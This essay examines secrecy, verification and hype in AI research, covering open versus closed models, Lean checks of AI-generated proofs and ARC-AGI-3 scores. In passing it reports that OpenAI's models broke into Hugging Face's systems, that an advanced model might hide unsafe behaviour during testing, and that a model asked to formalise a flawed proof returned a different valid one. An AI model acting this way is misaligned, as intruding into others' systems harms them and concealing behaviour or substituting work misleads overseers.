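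But the wartime orders are a poor analogy for commercial secrecy. An inventor under an order could not get a patent and often could not sell the product. In a sample of DuPont catalogues, chemicals covered by secrecy orders were mostly missing until the late 1940s. An AI company that hides its training method can still sell the model.

Murray and colleagues tested the incentive argument more directly. If restrictions encourage people to create new mice, loosening those restrictions should reduce the number of new mice, but the study found no reduction. This is good evidence about the academic community they studied, whose members can build careers on credit for a discovery. It is much weaker evidence about a company that answers to shareholders and has to recover the cost of a huge training run.

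Celera is a closer match, and the incentive argument is quite strong in its case. The public project aimed to finish in 2005. After Celera entered the race in 1998, the public project moved its target to 2003, and many observers thought Celera was the reason. If they were right, and if Celera entered because it expected to sell its data, the prospect of restricting about 6% of the genes for up to two years led to the whole genome being finished about two years earlier. The earlier finish could easily have been worth a 20% to 30% loss of research on the restricted genes.

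Williams did not try to estimate this benefit. She took Celera's entry as given and suggested that a lump-sum payment might have been better than letting the company restrict use of the genes. A government could have bought Celera's rights and released the data at once. In principle, a secret AI method could be bought and released in the same way, but the buyer would have to set a price before seeing it, and the most valuable methods could be very expensive.

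The four studies give good reason to think that restricting access to a result leads other people to do less with it. They can't establish that a field with less secrecy would make more progress overall, because none of them measures both the research that secrecy helps fund and the research that it prevents.

### What carries over to AI

AI companies lose secrets when their staff move to rivals. A biochemist at Harvard in 1917 had no easy way to learn what a laboratory in Berlin was doing, but an AI company can hire someone who worked at a competitor. Contracts may forbid new employees to bring documents or describe confidential methods, but the employees still remember which approaches failed, and knowing what not to try can save months of work. Gross quotes a 1969 National Academy of Sciences report estimating that about 80% of the communication researchers relied on came through informal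 channels, before formal publication. If something similar is true of AI, withholding papers stops only part of the exchange of information. It most hurts people without informal contacts, such as university researchers whose colleagues have all left for industry.

Rivals may also rediscover what a company has hidden, as they did with GPT-2. Secrecy then delays the field only until another group makes the same discovery, but several groups end up doing the same work. If three companies each use a tenth of their computing power to find the same improvement, the computing power used by two of them adds little beyond some confirmation that it works.

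The shortage of computing power makes this duplication expensive. It also makes publishing less useful than it was in biology, where a researcher who gained access to an engineered mouse could start an experiment in an ordinary laboratory. If computing power limits how much research people can do, secrecy may mainly change which projects they choose, as it may have done with Celera's genes.

One finding from the First World War suggests a larger effect in AI. Scientists suffered most from losing access to the best 1% of foreign research, and AI companies are most careful to hide the methods behind their strongest models. Secrecy probably slows AI research outside the leading companies, but the percentages from genes and patents can't be used to estimate by how much.

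### The gap between open and closed models

Another kind of evidence is how soon other developers catch up. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in the field, estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models took about four months to match the performance of the best closed ones, up from about three months in its previous estimate.

Even if a company hides its weights, data and training methods, anyone may be able to download a model of similar measured ability only four months later. Secrecy therefore does little to stop others from reaching the same general level of capability. DeepMind's six-month embargo on sensitive papers is longer than that gap, so developers elsewhere may already have matched a paper's results by the time it appears.

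A company's secrecy may protect its methods for much longer than its lead. An open model may earn the same score using different methods, and its developer may also keep those methods secret. Such a model doesn't much help people who want to understand why a model works.

The gap between open and closed models also doesn't measure how much secrecy slows research. Part of it would exist even if everyone published everything, because the leading closed developers can afford more computing power. Companies can also use a new model internally before releasing it, in which case the real gap is longer than the public one. An open developer may have caught up by training on a closed model's answers, which takes far less research than finding the method independently. Open models can also look closer than they are if their developers have concentrated on the tests used in the comparison.

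Even a perfect measurement of the gap between open and closed models would not show how fast the whole field is moving, which matters most here. The models could stay four months apart whether progress was fast or slow. If secrecy made every developer waste a fifth of its effort on repeating other people's work, the gap might not change at all. The increase from three months to four is also weak evidence that secrecy has become more effective, because it could equally come from a difference in spending or the timing of a few releases.

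### AlphaFold 2

Open release can help researchers who use AI systems as well as those who build them. A clear example is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. In 2021 DeepMind released the code and weights, along with a large free collection of predicted shapes.

The Innovation Growth Lab, which studies policies for science and innovation, later examined what researchers did with AlphaFold 2. Those who used it went on to submit more new experimentally determined protein structures than comparable researchers who didn't. Research linked to the program was also more likely to be cited in clinical papers and patents. A rough prediction apparently helps with the experiment, though one might have expected a program that predicts structures to discourage people from determining them in the laboratory.

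This comparison is weaker than the natural experiments, because researchers chose whether to use AlphaFold 2. The most ambitious laboratories may have adopted it first, and perhaps would have produced more structures anyway. The comparison also doesn't separate the value of the program from the value of its openness. DeepMind could have kept the weights private and let biologists submit sequences through a website, and many of them would have got what they needed. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind released on stricter terms, offers only a rough comparison, because the two programs also differ in what they can do.

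AlphaFold 2's users were mostly biologists, so their success doesn't show whether the release helped anyone build better AI. Some people find the release attractive because it advanced medicine without obviously bringing more powerful general systems closer.

### When a slowdown is welcome

The economists who studied patents, genes and mice could reasonably treat less research as a loss, but many people who worry about AI would not. Someone who thinks developers are building powerful systems faster than they can learn to control them may see a 20% fall in follow-on research as a benefit, and may even be glad that rival companies waste computing power on the same experiments.

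People who want AI to advance more slowly should still care which research secrecy slows down. If developers hide their safety techniques along with everything else, work on controlling AI could suffer as much as work on making it more capable. And if secrecy persuades investors to pay for research that they would not otherwise fund, it may speed up the leading companies while it holds back everyone else. Anyone who accepts this incentive argument and wants slower progress has a reason to make the companies publish.

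## Does secrecy let errors stand?

The natural experiments on wartime science, secret patents and restricted genes measured how much research people did, not how much of it was right. A field can produce results quickly while many of them are false. So even someone who would welcome slower progress in AI has reason to object to secrecy if it keeps mistakes from being corrected.

To find a mistake in a published result, a sceptical reader may need the training data, the code or a full account of the method. Suppose a company announces that its model answered 90% of the questions in a medical exam correctly. If the model saw the questions during training, the score is no evidence of medical knowledge, but only someone who can search the training data will find that out. If the marking program counts blank answers as correct, a critic needs the code to discover it. If the company ran the exam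 twenty times and reported only the best result, a critic needs an account of the method that includes the other nineteen runs. A critic who finds a mistake but has signed an agreement not to publish can report it only to the company.

### What AI papers let readers check

Academic AI papers now give readers much more to work with than they used to. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) examined 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. After comparing a language model's judgments with those of people, they had the model read each paper, and they kept the 52,328 that reported experiments. They recorded whether each paper offered code, used a public dataset, explained how it split the data between training and testing, outlined its algorithm in pseudocode, and described the hardware, software versions and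 experimental settings.

| Share of experimental papers that | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| offered code | 13% | 69% |
| used a public dataset | 68% | 91% |
| did both | 11% | 64% |
| did neither | 29% | 4% |
| documented at least five of the seven items | 8% | 43% |

Coakley and colleagues used these figures to estimate that the share of papers whose conclusions another team could reproduce rose from 28% to 64%. They didn't rerun any experiments. They took their success rates from an earlier study, whose researchers had reproduced 86% of the papers that shared both code and data and 33% of those that shared only data. In 2024, 64% of papers shared both and another 27% used public data without sharing code, so the estimate for that year is 0.64 × 86% + 0.27 × 33%, or about 64%.

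The earlier rates come from six successes in seven papers and five in fifteen. With so few papers, the true rate for those that share everything could be from about 49% to 97%. The language model also checked only whether a paper mentioned a link to its code, and the link might lead to incomplete code or to nothing. The growth in sharing is therefore much better established than the growth in reproducibility.

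Four of the five conferences introduced checklists asking authors about these items, and the fifth introduced a guideline, but documentation had already begun to improve. It improved faster after these changes in only 15 of the 35 comparisons, which is no better than chance. Researchers seem to have changed their habits without much help from formal rules.

The evidence on companies is harder to interpret. The share of papers with at least one author from industry has fallen since a peak between 2018 and 2021, but since 2018 these papers have usually documented more of the seven items than purely academic ones. Coakley and colleagues suggest this is because companies now publish mainly work that no longer gives them a competitive edge, written by researchers who follow academic habits. If so, the better documentation may not mean that companies have become more open.

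Suppose a company writes 100 papers a year and shares the code for the 50 that matter least to its business. If it stops publishing the other 50, the proportion of its published papers with code rises from 50% to 100%, although it shares no more code than before. The conference data include only papers that appeared, so they can neither confirm nor rule out that companies withheld work in this way. A falling share of papers doesn't necessarily mean fewer papers, because the total grew tenfold over the decade.

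### AlphaFold 3

In May 2024 *Nature* published a paper on AlphaFold 3, the successor to DeepMind's protein program, without the code that the journal's policy normally requires. The new program could predict how proteins bind to other molecules, including possible drugs. Scientists could use it through a website, but the site limited the number of predictions and did not let them try drug molecules of their own choosing. So they couldn't test the ability that mattered most to Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company, which designs drugs.

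More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest. *Nature*'s editors answered that private companies pay for much of the world's research and that journals should encourage them to submit it to peer review. DeepMind soon promised to release the code. It did so in November 2024 and let academics apply for the weights.

The editors' argument had some merit, since the paper described the method well enough for other groups to build similar programs before DeepMind released its own. But a similar program is a poor test of the original, because if it performs worse, nobody can tell whether the paper's results were exaggerated or the new program is faulty.

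### What a Lean check guarantees

Secrecy about code and data should matter less in mathematics, because a reader with enough knowledge and patience can check every step of a written proof. But in autumn 2026, OpenAI produced proofs much faster than mathematicians could read them, and it relied on the computer language Lean to check many of them.

In Lean, an author writes the definitions, theorem and proof as code, and the program checks that every step follows from earlier steps and accepted axioms. If the whole file passes, with no gaps and no extra axioms, the theorem as written in Lean is almost certainly true. People must still check that the Lean theorem means the same as the English one, and judge whether the result is new and important and whether it credits the right people.

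A passing Lean check may also be no evidence that the proof in the accompanying paper is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrated this with school algebra. They gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and a false proof that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². That factorisation is wrong, since at x = 0 the original equals 1 and the factorised version equals −1. When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it found the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. Someone who heard only that the Lean file had passed might have thought the original argument was sound.

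The usual procedure encourages AI models to replace the written proof with a different argument. A model revises its Lean proof until the program accepts it, but the program doesn't compare that proof with the written one. If the written proof is wrong, a faithful translation will never pass, so the model can succeed only by finding a different argument. Translating the Lean proof back into English doesn't help much, because someone then has to check that translation.

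Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than deciding whether any given program will ever stop (the halting problem), which no computer can do in general. Their result covers all possible texts, so it doesn't prevent anyone from comparing one paper with one Lean file, as they went on to do.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars, is to determine whether a flow that starts out smooth can break down, with the equations giving some part of the fluid an infinite speed. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved that it can. The company said the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about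 OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

OpenAI released both a paper and Lean code, and Bastounis and colleagues found that they don't match. At one point the paper claims to bound the first *m* derivatives of one function by controlling *m* + 4 derivatives of another, but the closest result in the code requires *m* + 5. The code's result is weaker, so it can't confirm the paper's claim. Elsewhere the code reaches a different bound from the paper's by a different argument.

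Bastounis and colleagues did not claim that the paper's proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reported that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. So the theorem is probably true, but the written proof still needs the same scrutiny as any other. Outsiders could find the mismatch within a month because they had both the paper and the Lean code. If OpenAI had only announced that its proof had passed a Lean check, they would have had nothing to compare.

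Mathematicians who spoke to NPR believed that the proof was technically correct, but they had learned little from the 166-page manuscript because it was so hard to read (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). A reader who can't follow an argument can't notice that one of its steps is false or reuse its methods safely.

Lean also couldn't show whether OpenAI had solved the problem people cared about. Howlett reported in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seemed eligible for the prize only through a controversial loophole.

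It also could not settle who deserved the credit. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published his own results on the same day, under protest and before he thought they were ready. According to Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work*, he said that OpenAI had turned to this problem only after hearing about his work, and had twice asked him to drop a co-author who worked for Anthropic. Sébastien Bubeck, the OpenAI researcher he named, called the allegations "false and inflammatory". Records of what OpenAI's staff knew and what they gave the model might resolve the dispute, but the company holds them.

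Mistakes about credit are easier to find when the work is public. OpenAI announced another set of results in August, saying there had been no progress on the main result for these problems in at least a decade. Experts who read the nearly 250-page paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

### The 722 manuscripts

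In September OpenAI also said that its model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems, but it didn't say which, so specialists had nothing to check. They had been much quicker to correct the company's mistaken 2025 claim about problems posed by Paul Erdős, because those problems were on a public list whose owner knew what the entries meant. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* describes that correction.

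On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related results. The next day it withdrew three of them because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. It revised another 14, correcting some proofs and claims, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said its own audit found it, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. If OpenAI is right, running the same audit a few days earlier would have spared other people from reading three broken papers. If outside experts found the error, publication helped expose it, as advocates of openness say it does.

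By late November, only about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field, number theory. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one of those had passed a Lean check.

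OpenAI had reason to publish the manuscripts before people had verified them all. Verification could have taken years, and nobody could have used the correct results in the meantime. OpenAI called the manuscripts "raw research data" rather than polished papers, warned that results without a Lean check might be wrong, and promised to withdraw any that it couldn't repair. It also offered to pay for workshops where mathematicians could study the results.

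But checkers' time is scarce. If one expert needed a week to read each manuscript carefully, the whole set would take about 14 years. Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. That would have been easy for the company and would have directed readers to the results most likely to be worth their time. Members of the Association for Human Mathematics pledge not to work with commercial AI companies. The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* reported that the association called the release a demonstration of power rather than scholarship and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

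Sutherland asked more specifically that OpenAI publish the problems its model had failed to solve. The company had posed about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and had kept the results it judged significant. If the model produced a persuasive but false proof for just 2% of the problems, that would make 80 false results, a large number to be hidden among 372 groups. The real rate may be much lower, and Lean would catch false theorems among the formalised results. But outsiders need the failures and the prompts to estimate the rate, and OpenAI released only statistics on the attempts and summaries of some of the model's reasoning.

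### The Yang–Mills proof

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and its predictions agree extremely well with experiments. To solve the Millennium Prize problem about the theory, mathematicians must prove that it exists as consistent mathematics and that it has a "mass gap", meaning it predicts no massless particles. On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had proved existence. The company also claimed an existence proof for what it called a "unified completion" of the Standard Model, the theory of the known particles.

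OpenAI gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five outside physicists but did not publish it. The committee wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it. The company said it had postponed release until the Lean version was complete because the work was so long and complex. But *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (Woit, 2026) quotes dates showing that OpenAI had finished the Lean version of the Yang–Mills proof on 16 October, ten days before the announcement. Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University and is a persistent critic of hype in physics, also reported that the independent group of mathematicians advising OpenAI on releasing its results had called for the proof's immediate release.

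On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied and published the Lean code, which runs to about a million lines. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains that the physicists had checked whether the code corresponded to the problem, which Lean does not check. They added that they did not claim to fully understand the written proof. By 26 November they had also released the written proof, after what they called "a good deal of controversy".

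The committee defended the delay as a responsible check on a claim it had neither expected nor asked for, and compared its role to that of the moderators who screen preprints. A false proof of that length could waste a great deal of other people's time, and waiting a month for a theorem does little harm, so this would be a good defence if OpenAI had not already announced that the proof existed. A reader of *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit's post about the eventual release, remarked that moderators don't post extraordinary titles and abstracts while withholding the papers.

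The secrecy did more to protect OpenAI's description of the result than to protect any error in the proof. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Woit quoted the official statement of the prize problem, which excludes "weak-existence" proofs unless they also establish further properties of the theory. Roughly, a weak-existence proof shows that a series of approximations has some limit but doesn't show enough about what the limit is like, so the limit might be a trivial theory in which particles never interact. Woit argued that OpenAI's proof was of this kind, and that the company was therefore wrong to imply it had solved half of the problem. He also objected that the supposed completion of the Standard Model had no Higgs field, which the model needs to give particles mass.

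Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement, called the proof a "very important milestone". That doesn't answer Woit, because a proof can be a milestone and still fall short of the prize. By late November the committee had accepted the existence proof, specialists still disagreed about how much it established, and nobody claimed to have proved the mass gap. Woit described the committee's assessments of the work on the Standard Model as highly incomplete. He may be wrong about the mathematics, but for the first two weeks, while the announcement was in the news, nobody outside OpenAI and the committee could have settled the question.

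Secrecy at AI companies can also encourage secrecy among academics. In *Getting Access*, Woit wrote that a physics workshop in October had closed some panels to people connected with AI companies. Many participants feared that the companies would take their ideas and develop them with better models. His account is second-hand. If academics do stop discussing unfinished work, they lose one of the easiest ways to catch mistakes.

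### The right to report a model's failures

Mathematicians eventually got to read OpenAI's proofs. People who test an AI company's models usually need its permission to start, and a contract may give the company a say in what they publish. How much this matters depends on the kind of control the company has.

Suppose outsiders think there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious flaw, and that an evaluator would find such a flaw 70% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the evaluator can publish freely, a clean report should lower the outsiders' estimate to about 7%. If the company can delete unwelcome findings, a clean report will appear whatever the evaluator found, so their estimate should stay at 20%. If the company can block a report but not alter it, a clean report is still good evidence, and a missing report suggests a flaw, provided that outsiders know the test took place.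 Evaluators who can't get the right to publish freely should therefore at least insist on announcing their tests in advance.

Companies have legitimate reasons to see a report before it is published. They may need time to fix a flaw before criminals read about it, which a fixed delay would give them. The report may also contain details that would help someone build a weapon, but those can be removed. Neither reason requires a veto over the conclusions, like the one Boots used against Betty Dong's study of its thyroid drug.

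Safety claims need outside checks more than most claims do, because they say that something will not happen. To be 95% confident that a model misbehaves less than once in 1,000 uses, a tester needs about 3,000 trials that resemble real use, with no failures. Readers can learn little from a company's report of "no failures" if it doesn't describe the trials. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, adds that an advanced model might hide unsafe behaviour during testing, so even a long run of successes could mislead.

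Navaie looked for independent checks in ten papers on AI safety. None cited a replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample is small, and Navaie was the only assessor. The measure is also rather harsh, because other teams usually try to replicate a result after it is published, too late for the original paper to cite them.

### Disclosure in grades

Navaie proposes a code of practice for safety research that would make claims easier to audit without certifying that any system is safe. The code includes a disclosure ladder with four levels, meant to reconcile openness with the need to protect dangerous information and trade secrets. Under such a scheme, a laboratory might, for example, describe a dangerous test to the public in general terms and show the details only to a few people qualified to check them.

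This is a sensible compromise in many cases where advocates and critics of openness disagree. Readers who can't see the evidence would at least know that someone else had seen it, and how much of it. A company's silence would also be more informative, because the company would have to say which level it had chosen.

The weak point is the choice of level, because a company can hide an embarrassing result by calling it hazardous, and outsiders can't dispute the label without seeing the result. Navaie includes a procedure for judging such claims and several safeguards against gaming the code, but they work only if the judges can examine the withheld material and don't depend on the company for income or access. A company that adopts the code alone may also lose an advantage to its rivals, which Navaie treats as a problem for institutions to solve. Journals could refuse papers that ignore the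 code and funders could refuse grants, but neither has much power over a company that announces its results in a blog post.

Navaie tested the scoring system on eight published papers and found fairly good agreement between assessments. This suggests that people can apply the code consistently, but it doesn't show that the code would reduce errors. Independent referees may also be too cautious. The five physicists who held the Yang–Mills proof did not work for OpenAI, yet they withheld the paper until other people objected.

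## What counts as hype

Peter Woit called OpenAI's Yang–Mills announcement a publicity stunt, but the physicists who checked the proof accepted it. Both judgments could be right, because a company can announce a correct result in a way that leads people to think it has shown more than it has.

Hype is a public claim that promises more, or with more confidence, than the evidence available to the speaker supports. The philosopher Intemann (2022), in *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"*, similarly defined it as exaggerating the benefits of scientific work, or the evidence for them, in a way that hides risks or leads people to conclusions the evidence doesn't justify.

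One of her examples is a trial that gave stem cells to 18 stroke patients, six of whom had serious adverse effects. The researchers had designed it to test whether the treatment was safe, so it couldn't show whether the treatment worked. The Washington Post ran a headline saying the researchers were "stunned" by an experiment that had helped a patient walk. The article mentioned the trial's small size and its purpose, but a hopeful reader would mostly remember the patient who walked.

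People can also hype a treatment by leaving things out. Many news stories described famous athletes having platelet injections for their injuries. Most of the stories didn't claim there was scientific evidence that the injections worked, but they also didn't mention that several trials had found none.

Every scientist who generalises goes beyond the evidence, so Intemann had to explain which exaggerations are wrong. She thought it depended on what the audience needs and how bad a mistake would be. Experts can allow for the enthusiasm in a grant application more easily than patients can when they read about a cure. In 2020 several national leaders promoted hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for COVID-19 based on small early studies. Some people overdosed on it, and patients who needed it for lupus faced a shortage. A claim with consequences like these needs better evidence than a claim about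 the age of a fossil. So two people can agree about the evidence but disagree about whether a claim is hype.

### Lies, honest mistakes and justified optimism

Lying means saying something you believe is false, so people who believe what they say can hype something without lying. Theranos said it could run many medical tests on a single drop of blood. It fabricated claims about what its technology could do, which Intemann considered fraud.

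A claim is hype if it overstates the strength of the evidence for it. A researcher who describes weak evidence as weak, and then turns out to be wrong, has made an honest mistake. Optimism is justified if the evidence is as strong as the speaker says, however extraordinary the claim. Hype doesn't depend on having something to sell, since advertising can be accurate and a professor with no product can hype a result in a journal. But readers know to discount an advertisement, and they may not notice that an executive who gives an opinion about the future of AI is also selling something.

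Whether a claim is hype depends on the evidence available when it was made, not on what happens later. Suppose a developer says its model is certain to pass some test within a year, when the evidence supports only a 30% chance. The claim is hype even if the model passes.

A sober claim can also be wrong. ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI on unfamiliar puzzles, launched its ARC-AGI-3 test in 2026. Its staff had expected AI to need many more moves than people, even on puzzles it solved. They treated this as a hypothesis and tested it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* then reported that Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels.

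### The Erdős posts

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and had partly worked out 11 others. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website listing these problems, called this "a dramatic misinterpretation". He explained that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing research that he had missed. Hassabis called the episode embarrassing, and OpenAI's researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of the posts, according to The Decoder.

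Weil's claim was false, but it was probably not a lie, since Bloom was bound to notice. It was still worse than an honest mistake, because GPT-5's solutions came with the papers it had found them in, and anyone who had opened one would have known that the problem was already solved. Sébastien Bubeck's wording was subtler. The Decoder reported that he knew what GPT-5 had contributed and still wrote that it had "found solutions". That is literally true of looking up an answer, but most readers would have taken it to mean that GPT-5 had proved something new.

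The exaggeration also distracted people from a useful result. Mathematicians often use different terms for the same idea, so finding out whether someone has already solved a problem can be slow. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, thought AI's most immediate value to mathematics was in helping with tedious tasks like this.

*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, acknowledges that AI models later produced proofs for some Erdős problems. Someone who predicted such proofs because they believed Weil's post would have been right for a bad reason.

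### Two true scores

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses, the software around a model that controls what it can use and remember. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. With the Provider Adapter, it also kept its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compressed long histories.

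| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | How models compare with the same minimal interface | How well a model does with features its developer designed |
| Astra's best score | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Cost of that run | $26,098 | $18,817 |
| Astra with its reasoning setting at "none" | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model | 7.8% | About 30% (OpenAI's estimate) |

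Both of Astra's scores are correct. OpenAI had already argued for the more generous set-up in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It has a point, since a person playing a game doesn't forget their train of thought after every move. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with the Standard harness. That harness also lets ARC Prize compare different companies' models fairly.

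The exaggeration came from mixing the two columns. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. That comparison makes Astra's score look almost 13 times as high as Sol's, but it was about eight times as high with the Standard harness and perhaps three times with the Provider Adapter. A commenter on the forum Hacker News complained that OpenAI's scorecard had shown 7.8% for Sol, although a note estimated that Sol would score about 30% with OpenAI's harness. If the commenter is right, the scorecard was a good example of implicit hype, because readers would naturally draw a wrong conclusion from accurate numbers.

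### Has AGI arrived?

When Astra came out, Brockman told reporters that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. He said AGI had arrived in bits and pieces rather than in one big moment, as he had once predicted, and that it would be "reasonable" to call Astra the first AGI, according to Fortune (2026). These were hedged opinions, but he ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", and Axios put that in its headline.

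Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", without defining the term. He had also said in March that AI had achieved AGI, but he was answering the podcaster Lex Fridman, who had asked when AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang pointed out that Fridman hadn't said the company must stay that valuable (Fortune, 2026). He didn't mention that standard in his September post. In *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026), the financial analyst Gil Luria said that Astra could meet the standard in theory, but that "it's a hypothetical" until someone builds such a company with AI.

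ARC Prize said it was not claiming Astra was AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently. Its games have fixed rules and clear goals, so even a perfect score is weak evidence about many other skills.

Gary Marcus gave a similar answer in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He thought the model looked impressive and was probably a genuine advance, but he didn't accept its ARC-AGI score as proof of AGI. After Huang's post, he objected that declaring AGI without first defining it confuses the debate, as Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reported. He estimated that Astra might meet one or two of ten criteria he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*.

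Roytburg described those ten criteria as a way to make tangible what a well-educated adult can do, but one of them is writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which very few such adults could do. The consultancy Forrester complained in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that critics such as Marcus were moving the goalposts, because several of the criteria sound more like superintelligence. That objection to the list is fair, but it doesn't help Huang, who had offered no criteria.

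Huang's statement was hype, judging by the evidence he gave. Brockman's is harder to judge. It was no exaggeration by Agüera y Arcas's definition, under which AGI arrived years ago. A single missing ability would make it false by Hassabis's definition, and Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was very confident that Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. Brockman left his listeners to choose a definition. Many would have imagined something like a human mind, which he had not shown Astra to be.

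Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", though he also said it was "sort of" here. If he was right about the term, Brockman's announcement contained almost no information about what Astra can do, but it could still impress people.

### Are warnings a form of promotion?

Some critics think that warnings of catastrophe promote AI as effectively as promises do. In 2021, Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts the claims of a technology's promoters but recasts their promises as dangers. *The Myth of AGI* (2025), by the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender, similarly argues that people use the term "AGI" to evoke awesome power, whether they expect limitless abundance or human extinction. Hanna and Bender advise readers to ask anyone who talks about AGI's promise or threat which social problems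 that person wants to cover up.

Their argument has some force, because someone who warns that a product might end civilisation implies that it works extraordinarily well, which may attract investors. Officials who spend their time on the risk of extinction also have less time for the harm AI is already doing. But Hanna and Bender's main examples of influence are the Stargate programme to build data centres and a vote in the US House of Representatives to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. They attributed both to promises of AGI, not to warnings about it.

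Warnings also invite regulation, which companies that want to grow quickly usually try to avoid, so a warning would be an unlikely way to promote a product. On the day Huang declared that AGI had arrived, OpenAI published an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who argued that no laboratory had solved the problems of controlling and monitoring AI well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. TNW's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) pointed out that Pachocki had also signed an open letter asking the US government to pace AI development.

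OpenAI also slowed Astra's release to add safety tests, and it later abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. A company that cared only about publicity could have issued the warnings and released the model anyway. But OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July, so it also had reason to fear lawsuits and angry customers. Regulation can also help a large company if smaller rivals can't afford to comply. Pauses are therefore good evidence that a company acts on its warnings, but weaker evidence that it does so out of concern for the public.

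Many people who give these warnings don't sell AI. Hanna and Bender mention Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who fears that a superintelligent AI would escape human control. His warnings might make OpenAI's products sound more powerful, but that gives him no obvious reason to invent them.

Intemann used a separate word, alarmism, for pessimistic exaggeration. She discussed Patricia Hunt, a biologist who noticed in 1998 that the eggs of her laboratory mice had suddenly deteriorated. Someone had washed the mice's plastic cages and bottles with the wrong detergent, which made the plastic release a chemical called BPA. Manufacturers used BPA in baby bottles, so Hunt warned the public, although her evidence came from mice. The industry called her an alarmist. Intemann thought the warning might be reasonable, because weak evidence can justify an alarm if the possible harm is serious.

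A small chance of disaster can justify a warning about AI, but not an exaggerated one. If a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a disaster costing $1 billion, it is worth taking even if the disaster has only a 1% chance of happening. Someone who believes the chance is 1% should say so, and calling disaster likely would still be alarmism.

### Dismissals that went too far

Sceptics can also exaggerate, by being more certain than the evidence allows that AI can't do something. Intemann's term "alarmism" covers exaggerated doubts, although the word is awkward when sceptics are telling people not to be alarmed.

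Earlier in 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. These scores weren't enough to conclude that language models couldn't cope with unfamiliar situations, because a low score could reflect the harness as well as the model. By September that conclusion also looked badly wrong, even if one used only Astra's lower score.

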